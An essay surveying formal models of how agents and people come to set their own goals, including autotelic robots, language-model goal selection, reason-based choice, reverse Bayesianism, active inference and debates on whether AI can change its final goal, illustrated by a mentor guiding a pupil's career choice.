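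*Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) describes an autotelic agent, one that sets its own goals, with a simulated caregiver. The agent controls a simulated robot arm and can place five blocks in about 70,000 arrangements. On its own, it picks goals from the arrangements it has already come across. Occasionally the caregiver suggests an arrangement at the edge of what the agent has discovered. If the agent succeeds, the caregiver suggests a neighbouring arrangement that the agent has never seen. If the agent fails at the new one, it remembers both and can practise them later by itself.

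The agent never learned to build towers of four or five blocks without a partner, but it mastered all 11 kinds of arrangement in the test when a partner made suggestions in just 0.2% of episodes. An agent that picked its own goals based on its learning progress did better than one that picked them at random, but it didn't master all 11 kinds. When the partner made suggestions in 20% of episodes, it ran out of new ones after about 30% of the training, and the agent continued training alone.

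This comes closer to one agent enabling another to set its own goals than the experiments with empowering assistants did, since no recipient in those experiments had to form a goal. The partner's aim of suggesting something just beyond what the learner has managed so far also applies to any learner.

But the partner has a complete map of the possible goals, which nobody has for a pupil's life. It also stops when no goals are left on the map, so the experiment doesn't show how a helper should decide when to leave someone alone. The agent never has to give anything up, because it can build a tower on Monday and a pyramid on Tuesday, while the pupil will probably have to choose between medicine and music. The agent's rule therefore explains how it acquires skills, but not how anyone commits to one of them. The definition of teaching would also fit a partner that suggested only towers equally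 well.

### Goals from a language model

Other researchers have asked language models to pick goals, hoping that the models have learned people's sense of what is interesting. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let a small model read and write files and told it to invent its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognizing square numbers, which are all common exercises in training data. When it did not record a completed task, it often set itself the same one again. Nachkov and colleagues accept that the design and instructions of such an agent always limit its goals, even if the instructions are as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact".

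Larger models from 2025 also chose goals differently from people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Some recipes gave clues to others. The people got no extra reward for learning recipes and didn't know a test would follow, but they gradually explored and learned, in different ways. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were much alike. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as university students, helped only a little.

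Newer models may do better, and choosing potions is very different from choosing a career. But the lack of variety would matter if a school used one model to suggest ambitions to all its pupils.

### Noticing new reasons

A pupil can also come to prefer a career because she notices something about it. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) start with the idea that preferences follow from the properties that motivate a person, and add a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of these properties.

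The relation only has to rank the combinations, but scores make the ranking easier to follow. In this example, a secure income scores 3, playing music with others scores 4 and looking after patients scores 2. A career in medicine includes a secure income and looking after patients, while a career in music includes playing with others.

| Properties that motivate her | Medicine | Music | She prefers |
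| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure income | 3 | 0 | Medicine |
| Secure income, playing with others | 3 | 4 | Music |
| Secure income, playing with others, looking after patients | 5 | 4 | Medicine |

At home, where her father talks about money, only the income motivates her. A week with an orchestra makes her care about playing with others, and a week on a hospital ward makes her care about patients. Her preference changes twice, although the three scores stay the same.

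An enabling mentor could show her the properties of both careers and leave open which of them come to motivate her. She already knew that doctors look after patients, but on the ward she may find that this now matters to her, or that it doesn't. A mentor campaigning for music who knew her utility scores would arrange a visit to the orchestra but not to the ward. Both mentors show her only true things, but the campaigner chooses them to steer her towards music. This distinguishes the mentors more clearly than counting her options does, and it also applies to a pupil torn between carpentry and the navy. A modeller still has to specify how a property comes to motivate someone, and if the mentor controls that process, the model describes brainwashing.

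The weighing relation is a fixed standard at a higher level. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Reason-Based Rationalization*, call it the "fundamental preference relation". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares their approach to multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method that assigns utility to combinations of properties. A critic could therefore say that the last row was her real preference all along and that the mentor only informed her. But Dietrich and List also allow properties to stop motivating people. If at thirty she no longer cares about a secure income, the model gives no reason to treat the longest list as the right one.

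They also let people care about properties of the situation in which they choose. The pupil might care whether anyone pressured her, and she would then rank choosing medicine after a free look at both careers above choosing it after a campaign to persuade her. This makes the process part of the outcome. A modeller can do the same for the mentor, but here the pupil herself cares about the process.

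### Options that had never occurred to her

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) models someone who discovers a possibility she had never thought of. She adds it to the possibilities she already considered and scales down their probabilities in proportion, whereas in ordinary Bayesian learning a person rules out some possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

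For example, suppose the pupil thinks a music degree would lead to a job in an orchestra with probability 0.6 and to teaching with probability 0.4. Her mentor then mentions music therapy, which she had never heard of. The theory doesn't determine what probability she should give it, but if she chooses 0.2, the other two fall to 0.48 and 0.32, so an orchestra job is still one and a half times as likely as teaching.

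The theory constrains values even less. An axiom called invariant risk preferences requires an agent's ranking of lotteries to stay the same whatever acts she is considering. A classmate who scores medicine at 0, teaching at 0.75 and an orchestra at 1 must therefore keep those relative scores after hearing about music therapy. But she could score music therapy itself at 0.5 or 1.4, and the theory doesn't explain why she would choose either score.

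The axiom also excludes a change that a mentor might hope for. Hearing about music therapy could make the classmate realize that she wants to work with people who are ill, and she might then rank medicine above teaching. Karni and Vierø's theory covers the discovery of new options only when the old values stay unchanged. The pupil fits the theory even less well, because she has no settled ranking to preserve.

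People can also expect to discover things they can't yet describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend the theory to give such unknown consequences a probability and a utility. Suppose applying to university now is worth 0.6 to the classmate. If she takes a year off, there is an 80% chance that she finds nothing new, which is worth 0.5 because of the delay, and a 20% chance that she discovers a career she can't now imagine, which is worth u. The year is worth 0.8·0.5 + 0.2·u = 0.4 + 0.2u, so she takes it only if u is above 1, that is, if she values the unknown career more than an orchestra.

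A mentor can expand a mentee's awareness by mentioning careers, and a mentor who wants to steer her can leave some out. Even an honest mentor can't mention every career, so the mentor needs some way to decide which ones are worth her attention, and the theory doesn't provide one.

### Goals as predictions

In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, goals and beliefs are the same kind of thing. Jan Kulveit, who studies systems made up of people and AIs, explains it to Daniel Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or make it come true. If someone predicts that she will soon be holding a cup of tea, she can make the prediction come true by picking up the cup.

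By itself, this would only lead an agent to make its surroundings predictable. The theory therefore adds "fixed priors", predictions that experience never revises, such as a normal body temperature. Other goals develop from these. For example, someone learns that she usually wears a sweater when it is 10 degrees outside, and this belief works like a goal, making her pick up a sweater on the way out. Kulveit guesses that evolution can specify food, mates and perhaps status as goals, but that DNA has too little room to specify a career. People end up in different careers largely because they had different experiences and absorbed different parts of their culture.

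On this account, a mentor influences a pupil's goals by influencing what she experiences, so a week with an orchestra gives her new material for predictions about herself. Of all these models, this one explains the most about where a career goal could come from, since nobody has to list the possible careers in advance. But it also counts addictions and bad habits as goals. If her father has always told her that she will be a doctor, and she firmly expects to be one, the model counts medicine as her goal just as if she had chosen it. The mathematics is also unfinished, as Kulveit acknowledges, and the model may not be a real alternative to utility. If the logarithm of each probability counts as a utility, an agent of this kind maximizes expected utility, apart from what it does to gain information.

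### Agents made of agents

The pupil may be undecided because one part of her wants her father's approval and another wants to play the cello. Some AI safety researchers want a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, which would cover a divided person as well as a company and its departments. It would describe every level with the same kind of mathematical object, and each level could have its own beliefs and goals about the other levels. For example, a company might want its employees to be more loyal. The most ambitious hope is that such a theory could distinguish a mind that is kind to its parts from one that suppresses them, or identify fair ways for values to change.

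Existing theories don't do this. Game theory describes players with goals, but it doesn't usually treat a group of players as another player with its own beliefs. Mechanism design, the study of rules such as those of auctions, has people at one level and a set of rules at the next. These researchers find active inference more promising because it describes everything as something like a belief, and because predictions and corrections pass up and down between levels.

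A toy model shows one way to decide when a group counts as a single agent. In the model, a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the unique best choice. Suppose two players can each pick heads, pick tails or toss a fair coin. One player might toss because she wants to avoid a match and believes her opponent will predict and match any definite pick. Tossing would then avoid a match half the time and picking never would, so tossing shows intent. The other player's toss can show intent in the same way.

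If both toss, however, they show no collective intent, because a random mixture can't be the only best choice, as in rock, paper, scissors. If both pick heads, they show collective intent, because a utility of 1 for two heads and 0 for anything else makes their joint choice the only best one.

By this test, a mentor and pupil who together settle on medicine can count as one agent with a single aim, even if the mentor brainwashed the pupil. The test concerns what the pair does, so it can't show whether one member treated the other well.

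### Coalitions with rules instead of a shared utility function

Another proposal starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under fairly mild conditions, if several people who maximize expected utility form a group that also does so, the group must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob both want as much cake as possible, and each values every slice equally. The group then gives the whole cake to whoever has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent between all divisions, so a tiny bribe could lead it to give everything to one of them. As with the weighted sum of music and science, an even split never ranks above all other divisions.

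The proposal is to hold a group together with procedures that give its members no reason to cheat. When two people share a cake, for example, one can cut and the other choose. In a mind made of parts, prediction markets could combine the parts' beliefs, auctions could select plans and votes could settle values. The group then needs a fixed procedure but no utility function of its own. Among these models, the proposal is therefore the clearest exception to the pattern of a fixed objective at a higher level.

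Critics think the cake example is unfair to utility-based models. If Alice and Bob value every slice equally, each should prefer an even chance of slightly more than twice as much cake to a guaranteed share. Critics add that agents who could bargain freely would agree on an outcome that neither could improve on without hurting the other, and that maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities can often produce such an outcome. Defenders reply that real agents may lie about what they want, and that nobody can foresee every decision when a group forms. Another critic worries that a mind made of competing parts would not keep stable goals, which is a serious drawback in a powerful machine but perhaps less serious in a teenager.

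One reader compares cutting and choosing to good methods of self-therapy, in which the part of a person leading the session can offer things but not force them. A mentor could do the same by planning two summers and letting the pupil pick. But the procedure protects the chooser only if the cutter can't change the chooser's preferences. If Alice first convinces Bob that the cherry is the only part worth eating, she can cut it off, let him choose it and keep the rest. Similarly, a mentor who made his pupil dread auditions could offer her a free choice between a summer at a hospital and a summer of auditions.

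The procedure also needs parts that already have goals. It could explain how a pupil with divided aims reaches a decision, much as the theory of chosen preferences does, but not where the parts came from.

### Whether an agent can change its final goal

Philosophers use "autonomy" to mean the ability to decide on one's own goals or principles. Many writers on AI have thought that a rational machine couldn't have this ability. They reasoned that such a machine judges every action by its final goal, so it would never change that goal, because doing so would make it less likely to achieve it. On this view, people who change direction in life never had a clear final goal.

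Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, replies that an agent's goal depends on how it understands the world. A machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible will eventually have to decide whether something shaped like a paper clip still counts as one when no paper is left to clip. Precise technical language doesn't avoid the problem, because scientific terms depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. An order to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, would be baffling today. Likewise, a pupil who has always wanted "to help people" may still describe her goal that way after visiting a ward but understand it differently.

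Totschnig also argues that any machine with a general understanding of the world would know that goals need justification, and would adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognized. This argument is less convincing, because an agent could understand that its goal has no justification and still pursue it, as people do with habits they can't defend. The values an agent uses to judge its goals also look like a higher-level standard, although Totschnig thinks an agent could discover or choose them for itself.

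Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees that machines may change their goals, but for more ordinary reasons. No machine has a perfect model of the world, so a machine might change its own utility function by mistake. A machine with limited time may also settle for an action that is good enough, even if that action changes its goal. Dennis describes a hierarchy in which a machine makes paper clips because this serves humanity, and switches to something else once there are enough. Its highest utility function never changes, but Dennis doubts that this rules out full autonomy, and many people would call such a machine autonomous.

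This seems right for the pupil too. She may always have wanted a good life, but that leaves almost everything open, and she mostly needs help working out what a good life would be for her. It matters how far the fixed part determines the rest. The robot's rule determines which tower it practises next, whereas a need to stay warm doesn't determine which career a person should choose. But a vague top-level goal doesn't limit a helper much either. A mentor who talked her into medicine could sincerely believe that he was helping her have a good life.

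In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, João Dias Ferreira (2026) defines an agent as autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorization to act on their behalf. This definition does not depend on where the agent's goals come from. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous even though people gave it the goal of winning, while a program that writes code for a customer is not. An autonomous agent still has an owner who is responsible for it and can shut it down.

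This definition is useful for deciding who is accountable for a machine's actions, and it is easier to check than the history of the machine's goals. But it counts a pupil whose mentor brainwashed her into medicine as autonomous once nobody has authority over her. It also implies that a pupil who freely chose music is not autonomous while she plays for her mentor's choir at his request. The definition concerns whether an agent is free from orders, whereas the enabling relation concerns whether the agent sets its own goals.

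Ferreira's framework is more useful for describing the helper. It describes a "symbiotic" assistant that stays with a person over time, under a mandate she can revoke, and supports her judgment without replacing it. If a mentor worked under such a mandate, his pupil could dismiss him when he started campaigning, but only if she noticed the campaign and still wanted to stop it.
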